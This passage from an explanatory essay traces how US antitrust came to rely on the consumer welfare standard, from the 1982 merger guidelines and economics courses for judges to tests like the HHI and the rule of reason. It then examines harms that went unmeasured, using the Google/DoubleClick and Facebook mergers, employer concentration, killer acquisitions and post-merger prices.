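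Enthoven's office was one of the places where this style entered government. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a defense research institute, had worked out ways to compare the cost and effectiveness of weapons. One of them, Charles Hitch, took these methods to the Defense Department in the early 1960s. In 1965, President Johnson ordered other federal agencies to adopt them. Berman explains in a Niskanen Center interview, *Did economists move Democrats to the right?* (2022), that the agencies then needed people who could do this analysis, and that new public policy schools trained them.

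Berman's argument about antitrust draws largely on evidence from Harvard. Donald Turner, the Harvard lawyer and economist behind the 1968 merger guidelines, had earlier worked with Kaysen to rank the goals of antitrust. Williamson noted that they put efficiency and technical progress above reducing market power. Turner hired economists, including Williamson, to advise him at the Justice Department. In *The Merger Guidelines of the U.S. Department of Justice*, Williamson later complained that people undervalued or ignored Turner's part in bringing economics into enforcement. The department set up a permanent office of economists in the early 1970s, and the FTC's Bureau of Economics gained more say over which cases to bring.

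Niefer (2022), reviewing Berman's book in *The Price of Efficiency*, concludes from it that Harvard's liberals did as much as Chicago's conservatives to make efficiency central to antitrust. Peinert, a political scientist, disagrees. He thinks center-left economists played a minor role and that Bork, Posner, Stigler and Frank Easterbrook, another Chicago lawyer, mattered most. Harvard's economists worried that a few large companies could easily collude, while Chicago's took the companies' size as a sign of efficiency. Berman concedes in the interview that conservative economists had more influence in antitrust than in other areas.

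Turner wrote the 1968 merger guidelines as an economist, and they were very strict, so the economic style did not by itself lead to weak enforcement. The later leniency came more from the Chicago school's assumptions about large companies. But Harvard had already helped turn antitrust into a subject for economists, and Berman observes that economists tend to think of power narrowly, as the ability to raise prices. An official who thinks this way could be very strict about mergers and still have no reason to ask about a company's influence in Congress.

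### The 1982 merger guidelines

President Reagan put William Baxter, a Stanford law professor, in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Baxter issued new merger guidelines in June 1982. They aimed to stop mergers from creating or increasing market power, whereas Turner's version had aimed to preserve market structures that encouraged competition. Officials still measured market shares, but now used them as evidence about future prices. They no longer treated a fall in the number of independent grocers as a harm in itself.

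The guidelines did not adopt Williamson's trade-off, however. Except in extraordinary cases, the department would not let savings excuse a merger it would otherwise challenge. If officials had expected the merger in the example to raise prices by 10 percent, they would probably have opposed it despite the $216 gain in total surplus. The courts had been no more receptive to the argument that efficiency could justify a merger. *The Efficiency Defense Under Section 7 of the Clayton Act* (Muris, 1980) found that efficiency had never played much of a role in merger cases, even though it seemed fundamental to antitrust.

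By 1982 Bork had largely won the argument that antitrust should have a single economic aim, but he had not won acceptance for total surplus as that aim. Lande recalls in *Proving the Obvious* that the Chicago School was "firmly in control" of antitrust in the early 1980s, which is why he wrote his reply. But the Justice Department's policy on cost savings was closer to Lande's position than to Williamson's diagram.

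### Teaching economics to judges

The new approach also needed judges who could follow an economic argument. In 1976 Henry Manne, a legal scholar, started a two-week economics course for federal judges. His center paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. The lecturers included Milton Friedman, a champion of free markets, and Paul Samuelson, a prominent liberal economist, although one regular instructor recalled that Manne kept the liberals to fairly safe topics. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the future Supreme Court justice, attended and praised the teaching as "far more intense than the Florida sun." By 1990 about 40 percent of federal judges had taken the course.

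Large companies and conservative foundations paid for much of this. Manne recalled that he asked eleven corporations for $10,000 each, in a pitch he "related heavily to antitrust," and that all of them paid. The donors clearly expected economics to help them, which suggests that these ideas spread more easily because they suited big business, though judges and officials may also have found them persuasive.

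*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) tested whether the course changed how judges ruled. The study looked only at judges who attended at some point, because judges who never attended already differed from those who did. It compared the change in each judge's decisions after the course with the change among colleagues on the same court who went in other years. The course took applicants in the order they applied and was often full, so the year in which a judge attended was partly a matter of luck. Courts also generally assign cases at random, so it is unlikely that trained judges heard different kinds of cases. The data covered about 200,000 federal appeals from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences.

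After the course, appeals judges used more economic language in their opinions. The increase was about half a standard deviation in the early years, when these ideas were new to most judges, but it faded over time. The judges also voted against federal labor and environmental agencies about 16 percentage points more often. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison.

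The result for the agencies is large but uncertain. In some versions of the analysis, judges appeared to be turning against the agencies before they took the course, so some may have signed up because their views were already changing. The effect also disappears when busier courts and years are given more weight. The study's design can't reliably show how long any effect lasted, because the judges used for comparison eventually took the same course.

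The evidence on antitrust is much thinner. Ash, Chen and Naidu reported in the abstract of their 2022 working paper that trained judges favored weaker antitrust enforcement, but the abstract of the version published in 2026 doesn't include that claim. In their 2024 manuscript, the main antitrust analysis had only about 100 cases, and most of its estimates were too imprecise to show an effect. A few pointed towards weaker enforcement, and none showed a significant shift towards stronger enforcement. The course also began only a year before *Sylvania*, so it can't explain much of the Supreme Court's change of direction.

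An earlier study by Michael Baye and Joshua Wright, which Ash and colleagues cite, found that losing parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with economics training. The training may have helped those judges decide complicated cases correctly. Lawyers may also have seen less point in appealing to higher courts that had come to reason the same way.

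## How the definition became tests and burdens of proof, 1982 to 2018

A footnote in the Justice Department's *1982 Merger Guidelines* defines market power to include a buyer's ability to push prices below the competitive level, which is broad enough to cover an employer's power over wages. But in all of the guidelines' main tests, officials start with a product that the merging companies sell and assess whether its price could rise. An official who followed these tests step by step would never have considered wages. From 1982 on, tests like these and the burdens of proof that courts added often determined which harms the government could act on, even where the legal definition was wider.

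### Defining the market

Officials use the hypothetical monopolist test to decide which products compete with each other. They ask whether the only seller of a group of products would profit from what the Justice Department's *1984 Merger Guidelines* call a "small but significant and nontransitory" price increase. In 1982 the department started with a hypothetical increase of 5 percent and considered how buyers would respond within a year.

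Suppose paint costs $12 a can to make and sells for $20, and people in a region buy 1,000 cans a month. A company that sold all of it would make $8,000 a month. At $21 it would make $9 a can, so it would still make more than $8,000 if it lost no more than 111 sales. If it lost only 50 sales to wallpaper, officials would treat paint as a market of its own. If it lost 200, the increase would lower its profit, so officials would add wallpaper to the market and run the test again.

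This gave officials a consistent way to settle disputes like the one over recycled aluminum in the Alcoa case. The department would count recycled products if buyers saw them as good substitutes for new ones, and would also count what a company made for its own use. By Judge Hand's figures, Alcoa's market share would then have been about 64 percent, instead of the more than 90 percent on which he based his ruling.

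The test depends on how buyers would respond to a price increase. The department admitted that it would often lack direct evidence of this and would have to infer it from past prices and from what buyers and sellers believed. The test can also give the wrong answer when the current price is already too high. If one company sold all the paint and had already raised the price to its most profitable level, any further increase would reduce its profit. The test would then suggest that paint competes with wallpaper, even though buyers were considering wallpaper only because paint had become so expensive. Economists call this mistake the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the Supreme Court counted other flexible wrapping materials as competitors of du Pont's cellophane.

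The test doesn't work for users of a free search engine or social network, because 5 percent of zero is zero. Officials could imagine a charge of a few cents instead, but people who would ignore a few extra cents on a can of paint might leave a free service if they had to enter a card number. Officials could also imagine a small drop in quality, such as more advertisements, but then someone has to decide what counts as 5 percent worse. The department knew that companies with market power might stop competing on things other than price, but it wrote the test only for prices. Officials can still run the test on the advertising side of the business, because advertisers do pay.

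### Measuring concentration

The 1968 guidelines measured concentration by adding up the shares of the four largest companies. The 1982 guidelines replaced this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares. If four companies have 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of a market, the index is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400, or 2,600. If the two smallest merge, it becomes 900 + 900 + 1,600, or 3,400. The older measure would have been 100 percent both before and after the merger, because the market never had more than four companies. The increase in the HHI always equals twice the product of the merging companies' shares, here 2 × 20 × 20, or 800.

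| HHI after the merger | When the department was likely to object |
|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | Rarely |
| 1,000 to 1,800 | If the merger added more than 100 points |
| Above 1,800 | If the merger added 100 points or more; it might also object at 50 to 100 |

A separate rule covered dominant companies. If the market leader had at least 35 percent of the market and was about twice the size of its nearest rival, the department was likely to object if the leader bought a company with as little as 1 percent.

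These limits were much looser than those of 1968. Donald Turner's guidelines had opposed a merger between two companies that each had 4 percent of a highly concentrated market. That merger would add only 32 points, so in 1982 the department would probably have let it through. The merger of Von's and Shopping Bag, which together had 7.5 percent of grocery sales in Los Angeles, could have added at most about 28 points.

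Lina Khan, who became chair of the FTC in 2021, later accused the agencies of using "administrative fiat" to sidestep the 1950 amendments and the Supreme Court's precedents. Kobayashi and Muris (2023) reply that the earlier law did much more than apply presumptions about market structure, and reflected a populist hostility to mergers. Khan is right that the department relaxed its policy without any change in the statute. The guidelines did not bind judges, who could still apply the old precedents, but only to mergers that someone challenged.

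The department warned that its cutoffs suggested more precision than the economics could support. In close cases it looked at other evidence, such as whether one of the companies had been an unusually aggressive competitor. The index uses only market shares, so like the older structural tests, it would not flag an insurance company's purchase of a hotel chain.

### New competitors and cost savings

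Even in a concentrated market, the department was unlikely to object to a merger if new competitors could quickly bring prices back down. Officials again assumed a 5 percent price increase and asked how much new entry it would attract within two years. A new paint factory counted as entry if someone was likely to build it within that period, while a varnish factory that could easily switch to paint within six months was already included in the paint market.

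This short window mostly helped the government, because companies could not excuse a merger by pointing to a rival that might appear in five years. But it also kept officials' attention on the near future. A merger that ended a promising research program might do most of its damage a decade later, which a two-year price forecast would not show. The department did have a rule against mergers that removed a likely entrant from a concentrated market. The rule seldom applied if three or more other companies were equally well placed to enter, unless there was strong evidence that the merging company was about to enter. Such evidence is hard to find for a young company whose plans are still changing, as officials later discovered with technology mergers.

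The department thought cost savings were "far easier to allege than to prove," so it would consider them only in close cases and on clear and convincing evidence. The companies also had to show that they could not achieve similar savings by growing on their own or through a less harmful merger. Officials therefore did not have to work through Williamson's trade-off for each deal. They allowed for efficiency mainly by leaving most mergers alone.

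The Justice Department was equally unwilling to count other benefits. Under an old doctrine, a company could sometimes buy a failing competitor, partly because this spared creditors, shareholders and local communities the losses from its collapse. The department kept this defense but interpreted it narrowly, and it considered weighing such noncompetitive concerns generally inconsistent with the antitrust laws. The prospect of a town losing its factory was not grounds for either blocking a merger or allowing one. The department updated its merger guidelines in 1984, and in 1992 it and the FTC issued their first joint version.

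### The cost of mistakes

Officials use merger guidelines to decide which cases to bring, while judges must decide how much doubt to resolve in the company's favor. Frank Easterbrook, a Chicago law professor who soon became a federal judge, gave the most influential answer in a 1984 article, *The Limits of Antitrust*.

Easterbrook assumed that courts would make mistakes, because judges and juries struggle with economic evidence and companies often find it hard to explain why a useful practice works. A court may condemn a practice that helps consumers (a false positive) or allow one that harms them (a false negative). The best rule minimizes the combined cost of both kinds of mistake and of the lawsuits.

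Easterbrook then argued that wrongful acquittals tend to correct themselves, because a monopolist's high prices attract new competitors and the members of a cartel are tempted to undercut each other. A wrongful conviction becomes a precedent, which discourages every other company from using the same helpful practice until a court or Congress changes it. He concluded that courts should give companies the benefit of the doubt. He admitted that markets might take a long time to correct themselves, and he thought the purpose of antitrust was "to speed up the arrival of the long run."

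How sure a court should be before banning a practice depends on how long each kind of mistake would last. Suppose a practice costs consumers $10 million a year if it is harmful and saves them $10 million a year if it is not. Competition would end the harm after 2 years, but a mistaken ban would last 20. Wrongly allowing the practice would then cost consumers $20 million, and wrongly banning it would cost them $200 million. If p is the probability that the practice is harmful, the court should ban it only if p × 20 is greater than (1 - p) × 200, so p must be above about 91 percent. If the harm would also last 20 years, the threshold would fall to 50 percent.

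In the main reply, *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis*, Baker (2015) accepts that courts should weigh the costs of both mistakes, and that the stricter rules of earlier decades probably discouraged some useful conduct. But he finds little reason to think that new competitors usually solve the problem quickly. Defenders of Easterbrook's view cite General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox as near-monopolies that eventually lost their dominance, but Baker points out that they generally kept it for decades. Dominant companies can also keep newcomers out, as Microsoft did when it excluded software that threatened Windows.

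Cartels last a long time too. Baker cites a study of 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They lasted more than eight years on average, and antitrust enforcement ended 80 percent of them. The sample includes only cartels that were caught, but Baker cites other research suggesting they are a reasonable guide to the rest. If the harm in the calculation lasted eight years, the court would need to be about 71 percent sure.

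Baker also disputes that mistaken precedents last longer than market power. The Supreme Court's record is mixed. It dropped its 1967 rule on dealer restrictions after ten years, in *Sylvania*, but kept its 1911 ban on minimum resale prices until 2007. A ruling that wrongly clears a company can also set a precedent, and other companies may then copy the harmful practice. The argument for favoring accused companies is therefore strongest where new competitors can enter easily and a ban would affect many harmless businesses. It is a weak basis for a general rule in markets that one company has dominated for twenty years.

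The Supreme Court has nevertheless built the idea deeply into antitrust law, according to *The Easterbrook Theorem* (Wright and Mungan, 2021). In two of its best-known later decisions, in 1993 and 2018, the Court repeated a warning from a 1986 case that mistakes can "chill the very conduct the antitrust laws are designed to protect."

### Prices below cost

The 1993 decision was about generic cigarettes. Liggett, a small manufacturer close to going out of business, had introduced them in plain packaging in 1980 at about 30 percent below the list price of branded cigarettes. By 1984 generics had 4 percent of the market. A fifth of the smokers who switched to Liggett's generics came from Brown & Williamson's brands, though Brown & Williamson sold only about 11 percent of branded cigarettes. It brought out its own generics and offered wholesalers larger discounts. Liggett claimed that Brown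 & Williamson was selling below cost to force Liggett to raise its prices, so that smokers would have less reason to abandon expensive brands. After a 115-day trial, a jury agreed and awarded Liggett $49.6 million. The judge tripled the award to $148.8 million but then overturned the verdict.

In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld the judge's decision. It held that a company suing over a rival's low prices must prove that the prices were below an appropriate measure of the rival's costs and that the rival had a reasonable prospect of recoupment, meaning that it could later earn back its losses, with interest, by charging more than the competitive price. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that without recoupment, consumers just get cheaper goods.

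The evidence met the first requirement. Kennedy accepted that a jury could find that Brown & Williamson had sold below cost for 18 months and had intended to harm competition. But the company had only 11 or 12 percent of the cigarette market, so its competitors would have received most of the benefit from any later price increase. The industry would have had to make about $9 in extra profit for the company to recover each $1 it lost. Generic prices rose after the price war, and the gap between generic and branded list prices narrowed from about 38 to 27 percent. But generics grew to about 15 percent of the market by 1989, and the Court found no proof that their prices had gone above the competitive level. Robert Bork represented Brown & Williamson in the Supreme Court. Three justices dissented.

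An attack on a rival is hard to distinguish from ordinary competition when both consist of lower prices, so the Court had good reason to be careful. Kennedy acknowledged that some price cuts above cost might drive out competitors in harmful ways, but wrote that stopping them was "beyond the practical ability of a judicial tribunal" without discouraging legitimate discounts. For example, a dominant airline might match a new rival's fares on every route until the rival ran out of money, and then raise them again. If the dominant airline's fares had stayed above cost, the rival would lose its case even if passengers ended up paying more.

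Predatory pricing claims fell into disuse over the next 25 years. *Bringing Reality to the Law of Predatory Pricing*, by Hemphill and Weiser, attributes this largely to the decision. The decline does not measure how much harmful pricing went unpunished, because the rule also discouraged suits by companies whose only complaint was that they could not match a rival's prices.

### The rule of reason and American Express

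Judges condemn a few practices automatically, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must first prove that the practice has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market, and loses if it can't. The evidence can be direct, such as higher prices, lower output or worse quality, or indirect, such as proof of market power together with some sign of harm. If the plaintiff succeeds, the company must justify the practice by its benefits to competition. If the company does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the company could achieve the same benefits in a less harmful way.

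*Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018) ended at that first step. American Express charged shops higher fees than other card networks, and its contracts barred shops from encouraging customers to pay with a cheaper card. A shop could not offer free shipping to customers who used Discover, for example. After a seven-week trial, a federal judge found that American Express had raised its fees to merchants 20 times in five years without losing a single large one. Discover had tried to win business by charging shops less, but gave up because shops could not steer customers to its cards. The judge also found that shops had passed the higher fees on to consumers throughout the economy.

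The Supreme Court held, 5 to 4, that proving fees had risen for shops was not enough. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a card network sells one product, a transaction, to a shopper and a shop at the same time, so the government also had to take into account what cardholders received. It needed to show that the network had raised the overall price of a transaction above the competitive level, reduced the number of transactions, or otherwise stifled competition in the market as a whole.

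Suppose a shop pays a $3 fee on a $100 sale and the cardholder gets $1 in rewards, so the net price of the transaction is $2. If the fee rises to $4 and the rewards rise to $2, the net price is still $2, and under the Court's rule the higher fee alone proves nothing. But the shop may cover the extra dollar by raising its prices for everyone. A customer who pays cash then pays more and gets no rewards, and the net price of a card transaction doesn't include that loss.

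Thomas had some strong evidence. The number of card transactions grew by 30 percent between 2008 and 2013, and Visa and MasterCard also raised their fees at shops that did not take American Express. The government had no reliable measure of the net price. Evans and Schmalensee (2019), economists whose work on two-sided platforms Thomas cited repeatedly, defend the outcome. They note that the trial judge found that American Express ran a two-sided platform but still defined a one-sided market.

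But growth in transactions does not show how many there would have been if shops had been free to steer customers. In his dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer compared the two services to gasoline and tires. A driver needs both, but cheap tires do not stop a gasoline monopolist from overcharging. He thought the findings about fees and Discover satisfied the first step, after which American Express could have tried to prove that its rewards justified the restrictions. The majority instead made the government account for the rewards before the company had to prove anything. *Market Definition and Anticompetitive Effects in Ohio v. American Express*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, warns courts against putting too much weight on the links between a platform's two sides.

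The four networks' market shares were 45, 26.4, 23.3 and 5.3 percent, which gives an HHI of about 3,290. In a merger case, a score that high would have raised serious concern from the start. It could not help the government here because the government had dropped its argument based on market power and relied only on direct evidence of harm.

### Unfairness to consumers

Under a separate part of its statute, the FTC can also act against unfair practices that have nothing to do with competition. In the 1970s it used this power against practices that it thought violated public policy, which alarmed Congress. In a 1980 letter to two senators, the FTC set out a narrower test. The practice must cause substantial injury that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition and that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. Congress wrote this test into law in 1994.

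A substantial injury usually means lost money, though it can also mean a risk to health or safety. The FTC wrote that it was not concerned with "trivial or merely speculative harms," and that emotional harm, such as offense at an advertisement that conflicts with some viewers' tastes or beliefs, would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A small injury to many people can count, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm. Emotional effects might also count in an extreme case with clear tangible injury, and the FTC gave the example of harassing late-night calls from debt collectors. But the FTC would have a much easier case against a company that overcharged a million customers by $1 each than against one that left a million customers slightly more anxious.

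The commission's reasoning was close to Easterbrook's. It normally expected the market to be "self-correcting," because dissatisfied customers would go elsewhere, and it planned to act mainly when a seller interfered with customers' ability to choose. It also left some harms to other agencies, and had turned down a request for a rule on aerosol propellants because scientific and legislative bodies with more expertise were already studying their safety. A 2003 FTC paper concludes that the reaction went too far, and that in the 1990s the commission almost entirely avoided using its unfairness power.

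### What the tools leave out

| Tool | What officials or judges put into it | What they cannot detect with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical monopolist test | The current price and the number of buyers who would switch | Worse terms for people who pay nothing |
| HHI | Shares of one market | Power that comes from a company's overall size |
| Entry test | New competition likely within two years | Damage that appears later, such as lost research |
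| Cost-savings test | Savings that the companies can document | Whether a saving came from efficiency or from weaker competition for workers |
| Recoupment test | Prices, costs and likely later profits | Harm from price cuts that stay above cost |
| Rule of reason after *American Express* | Net price, output and quality across both sides of a card network | Losses of people who do not use the network |
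| Unfairness test | Money lost and risks to health or safety | Most emotional harm |

Officials could use some of these tools on other harms if they had different data. For example, the two industrial bakeries sell to supermarkets across many states but are the only local employers of production-line bakers. If each has 1 percent of bread sales and half of the local jobs, their merger adds 2 points to the HHI for bread but raises the HHI for those jobs from 5,000 to 10,000. The 1982 footnote on buyers would have supported applying the same formula to jobs, but officials would first have needed data on how many bakers each company employed.

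## Harms that went unrecorded, and whether the standard was the cause

Between 2007 and 2014, American officials let Google buy DoubleClick and Facebook buy Instagram and WhatsApp, all without conditions. Critics of the consumer welfare standard often cite these mergers as failures, along with lower wages after employers merged, drug projects that a rival bought and ended, and higher prices. Defenders reply that the standard already covers most of these harms and that agencies and courts applied it badly. That reply is stronger for some harms than for others, depending on whether the obstacle was definition, measurement or proof.

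### Google and DoubleClick

Google offered $3.1 billion for DoubleClick, which made ad servers. Websites use this software to choose which advertisement each visitor sees, and advertisers use it to track the results. Google sold advertisements beside its own search results and brokered advertising space that other websites had not sold themselves. FTC staff investigated for nearly eight months, conducted more than 100 interviews and reviewed over 2 million pages of documents. In December 2007 the commissioners voted 4 to 1 to close the case.

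Google had been testing its own ad server, so the merger would remove a possible future competitor. In *Statement of Federal Trade Commission Concerning Google/DoubleClick* (2007), the FTC majority thought this would matter only if Google was uniquely placed to make the market more competitive, and decided Google was not. DoubleClick already had several rivals, and competition among them had pushed prices down. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour* (2007), Harbour found it hard to believe that a company worth nearly $207 billion, with Google's engineers and customers, could not have finished the ad server. Google stopped developing it after the companies announced the deal.

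Opponents of the merger also worried about privacy. Google knew what people searched for, and DoubleClick's software recorded which websites they visited. The majority answered that it had no legal authority to impose conditions unrelated to antitrust, and that privacy rules for just one company might harm competition. It did consider privacy as a feature on which companies compete, like quality. But Google and DoubleClick did not sell competing products, so the merger could not remove any competitive pressure between them to protect privacy.

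Suppose two email services compete partly by promising not to read their users' messages. If they merge, the new company has less reason to keep the promise, which would be a harm under the majority's approach. If one of them instead buys a company that tracks what people read on news sites, it learns far more about each user but doesn't lose a competitor, so there would be no harm under that approach.

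Harbour objected that the analysis left out the people whose data was at stake. The two companies' customers were websites and advertisers, who would profit if the merged company knew more about each person. As the majority saw it, the people being tracked had no business relationship with either company, so there was "no adequate proxy" for their interests. Other companies had told the FTC how Google could match the two sets of records using the internet address of a person's computer. Harbour suggested a temporary barrier between the databases to hold the companies to their statements that they did not intend to combine them. But she agreed with the majority that general privacy rules would be better than a condition on one merger. Leibowitz voted to close the case even though he thought the deal raised serious competition and privacy issues (*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz*).

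In 2016 Google changed its privacy policy so that it could combine DoubleClick's browsing records with the personal information in people's Google accounts. In 2025 a federal court found that Google had illegally monopolized the market for publishers' ad servers, where its main product came from DoubleClick. The court did not hold that buying DoubleClick was illegal, and the FTC may have been right that DoubleClick lacked market power in 2007. The FTC majority accepted that the loss of a competitor could be a harm but found the evidence for it too weak. The privacy claim failed mostly because of how the majority defined harm, since it would count a loss of privacy only where the two companies competed over privacy.

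### Instagram and WhatsApp

In 2012, Facebook agreed to pay $1 billion for Instagram, a photo-sharing service with no revenue. The FTC voted 5 to 0 to close its investigation and gave no reasons in its announcement. In letters to the companies, quoted in King & Wood Mallesons' *Federal Trade Commission allows Facebook's Instagram acquisition to go ahead* (2012), the FTC added that the decision was not a finding that the merger was lawful.

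British officials also cleared Facebook's purchase of Instagram. Seven years later, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) paid Lear, an economic consultancy, to review that decision and several others. In the resulting report, *Ex-post Assessment of Merger Control Decisions in Digital Markets*, Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues (2019) found that nearly 60 percent of the companies that Amazon, Facebook and Google had bought were no more than four years old. Officials have little to measure in a company that young. Instagram, for example, had no advertising revenue, so the merger added nothing to an HHI calculated from advertising revenue, however large Facebook was.

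Simmons & Simmons' *CMA publishes digital merger retrospective and calls for views* reports that Lear thought British officials had not fully analyzed the advertising side of the Instagram deal, though Lear stressed that this was clear only in hindsight. Slaughter and May's *CMA invites views on digital mergers while French shelve plans* adds that Lear identified no clear harm to competition from the mergers it studied, and that it found some significant benefits. But PYMNTS reports that Andrea Coscelli, the head of the CMA, later called the Instagram and WhatsApp deals "merger control gone wrong" and said that Instagram had helped Facebook offset declines on its own platform.

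It is hard to say who is right, because nobody can observe what Instagram would have become on its own. It might have competed with Facebook by showing fewer ads or collecting less data, or it might have struggled without Facebook's money and engineers. The FTC later sued over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and lost.

Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. The FTC dealt with privacy through its consumer protection bureau, whose director warned both companies that they had to keep WhatsApp's existing promises to its users. Such a warning can protect users from deception, but it does not make up for the loss of a competitor that might have offered them better terms than Facebook did.

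The European Commission (2014) examined the combined data only for its effect on competition in online advertising. It found no problem there, because advertisers would still have enough other suppliers and Facebook did not control most of the useful data. It said any other privacy concern was outside the scope of EU competition law. The legal scholar Inge Graef, writing on an LSE blog, agreed that pure privacy questions were outside the commission's remit, but objected that it did not seem to have considered how the combined data might affect competition for users.

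During the 2014 merger review, Facebook told the European Commission that it could not reliably match people's WhatsApp and Facebook accounts automatically. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The commission then found that the matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this (European Commission, 2017). It fined the company €110 million but left the merger's approval in place, partly because its review had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts. Accurate information would not have changed the decision, because the commission was not looking for a loss of privacy.

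### Wages after employers merge

American antitrust law has long applied to buyers who agree to pay too little. In 1948 the Supreme Court let sugar beet farmers sue refiners for fixing the price of beets, and in 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google and other technology companies for agreeing not to recruit each other's engineers. Hovenkamp argues in *Is Antitrust's Consumer Welfare Principle Imperiled?* that the consumer welfare standard protects workers for the same reasons it protects shoppers, and that only the word "consumer" fits badly. But he acknowledges that only a small percentage of cases have focused on harm to suppliers of any kind, including workers.

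In its statement on Google, the FTC listed environmental quality and a merger's "impact on employees" as concerns unrelated to antitrust. The commissioners may have been thinking only of layoffs, which often have nothing to do with market power. Hovenkamp (2020), in *Antitrust*, gives the example of two New York pediatricians who become partners and share one assistant. An assistant loses a job, but many other employers in the city still compete for assistants. Still, the FTC's statement gave officials no hint that a merger could hold down wages by removing a competing employer.

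Economists began to measure employer concentration widely only in the late 2010s. In *Labor Market Concentration*, first released in 2017, José Azar, Ioana Marinescu and Marshall Steinbaum used job advertisements from CareerBuilder to study more than 8,000 markets, each consisting of one occupation in one commuting zone. They calculated an HHI for each market from employers' shares of vacancies. The average market was highly concentrated by the standards the agencies applied to mergers. Advertised wages were 5 to 17 percent lower in a market at the 75th percentile of concentration than in one at the 25th, depending on the statistical method.

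These markets may be too narrow, because a payroll clerk can often become a bookkeeper, and many employers do not advertise on CareerBuilder. A declining local economy could also reduce both vacancies and wages. Kevin Rinz, an economist at the Census Bureau, used government payroll records instead and found that local concentration had generally fallen since the 1970s, even though national concentration had risen. Rising local concentration therefore can't explain why wages stagnated nationally, though concentration may still hold them down in particular places.

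Mergers provide better evidence because they change the number of employers suddenly. In *Employer Consolidation and Wages* (2021), Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt studied 84 hospital mergers between 2000 and 2010, using payroll figures that hospitals report to Medicare. They compared wages in places where hospitals merged with wages in places where none did. They found clear effects only after the 25 percent of mergers that increased concentration the most. Four years after those mergers, nurses and pharmacy workers earned 6.8 percent less than they otherwise would have, and other skilled staff earned 4 percent less. The study found no clear effect on workers who can do the same job outside a hospital, such as cafeteria staff.

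Hospitals choose when to merge, so a hospital in financial trouble might have held down wages even without merging. Prager and Schmitt checked for this by looking at mergers between hospitals in different areas, which disrupt the hospitals without reducing the number of local employers. Wage growth did not slow after those mergers. But the payroll figures are averages, so some of the change in wages could reflect which nurses stayed. Hospitals also employ unusually specialized people, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses.

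Throughout the years when antitrust officials were reviewing hospital mergers for their effect on prices, Medicare was collecting payroll figures that could have helped them measure the effect on wages. The law also allowed claims that a merger would lower wages, so this harm went unrecorded mainly because officials did not measure it.

Harm to workers would still have been difficult to prove. Hovenkamp warns that a company may spend less on labor because it has become more efficient, as when Chrysler bought Jeep and could sell both brands through one dealership. He suggests checking whether the company's output rose, as it should after a real saving, but officials reviewing a proposed merger can't yet observe that.

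### Drug projects that ended after a sale

A company that sells a profitable drug may buy a smaller company that is developing a competing drug, then end the project. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma looked for this pattern in data on about 16,000 drug projects. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug that treated the same kind of illness in the same biological way.

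Acquired drug projects were 23.4 percent less likely to show further development if the buyer had an overlapping drug, as Skrmetti and Frazier note in an article urging closer scrutiny of such purchases. If 20 of every 100 projects without an overlap made progress in a year, only about 15 of every 100 overlapping ones would. The difference was greater when the buyer faced little competition or its patent had many years left, which is when a new rival would reduce its profits the most. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. A disproportionate number of these fell just below the size at which companies had to notify the government.

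A buyer might also end a project because it already has a better one, or move the scientists to other work. The study tested several such explanations and found that they did not account for the pattern. A general presumption against acquisitions could discourage investment in young companies, as Skrmetti and Frazier concede, because investors often fund these companies in the hope that a larger one will buy them. More than nine in ten of the acquisitions in the study were not killer acquisitions. In *"Killer Acquisitions" Reexamined* (2024), the law professor Jonathan Barnett considers the evidence too limited to justify broad restrictions.

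The FTC was able to act against one purchase of this kind under the consumer welfare standard. Questcor sold Acthar, a drug for a rare seizure disorder in infants, and raised its price from $40 a vial in 2001 to more than $34,000. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a potential competitor. The FTC accused the company of illegally protecting a monopoly, and Questcor's new owner, Mallinckrodt, agreed in 2017 to pay $100 million and license Synacthen to another company. But the settlement came more than three years after the purchase, and most projects that buyers end don't involve a price high enough to attract attention.

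### Prices after mergers

The consumer welfare standard covers higher prices more clearly than any other harm. Orley Ashenfelter and Daniel Hosken chose five mergers from the late 1990s for *The Effect of Mergers on Consumer Prices* (2010), all of which officials had allowed but had probably found difficult to judge. The products included motor oil, breakfast cereal and pancake syrup. Using sales data from shops, they compared the merging brands' prices with those of products the merger should have affected less, such as store brands. Prices rose after four of the five mergers, typically by 3 to 7 percent.

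Five mergers that already looked suspicious can't show what happens after mergers in general. In *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015), John Kwoka combined the results of dozens of earlier studies and found that prices had usually risen after the mergers they covered. Two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, replied that much of the evidence came from a few industries and that Kwoka had not calculated how uncertain his averages were.

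The 2023 working paper *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* covers a much fuller set of mergers in packaged consumer goods. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and David Stillerman found that prices rose by about 1.5 percent on average, with large differences between deals. They also estimated, from the agencies' record of challenges, that officials stepped in only when they expected prices to rise by more than about 8 or 9 percent.

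Some of these mergers lowered prices, and an average price increase of 1.5 percent does not mean that officials should have blocked most of them. But a merger that makes cereal 5 percent more expensive harms consumers, so officials could object to it under the consumer welfare standard.

### Rising markups

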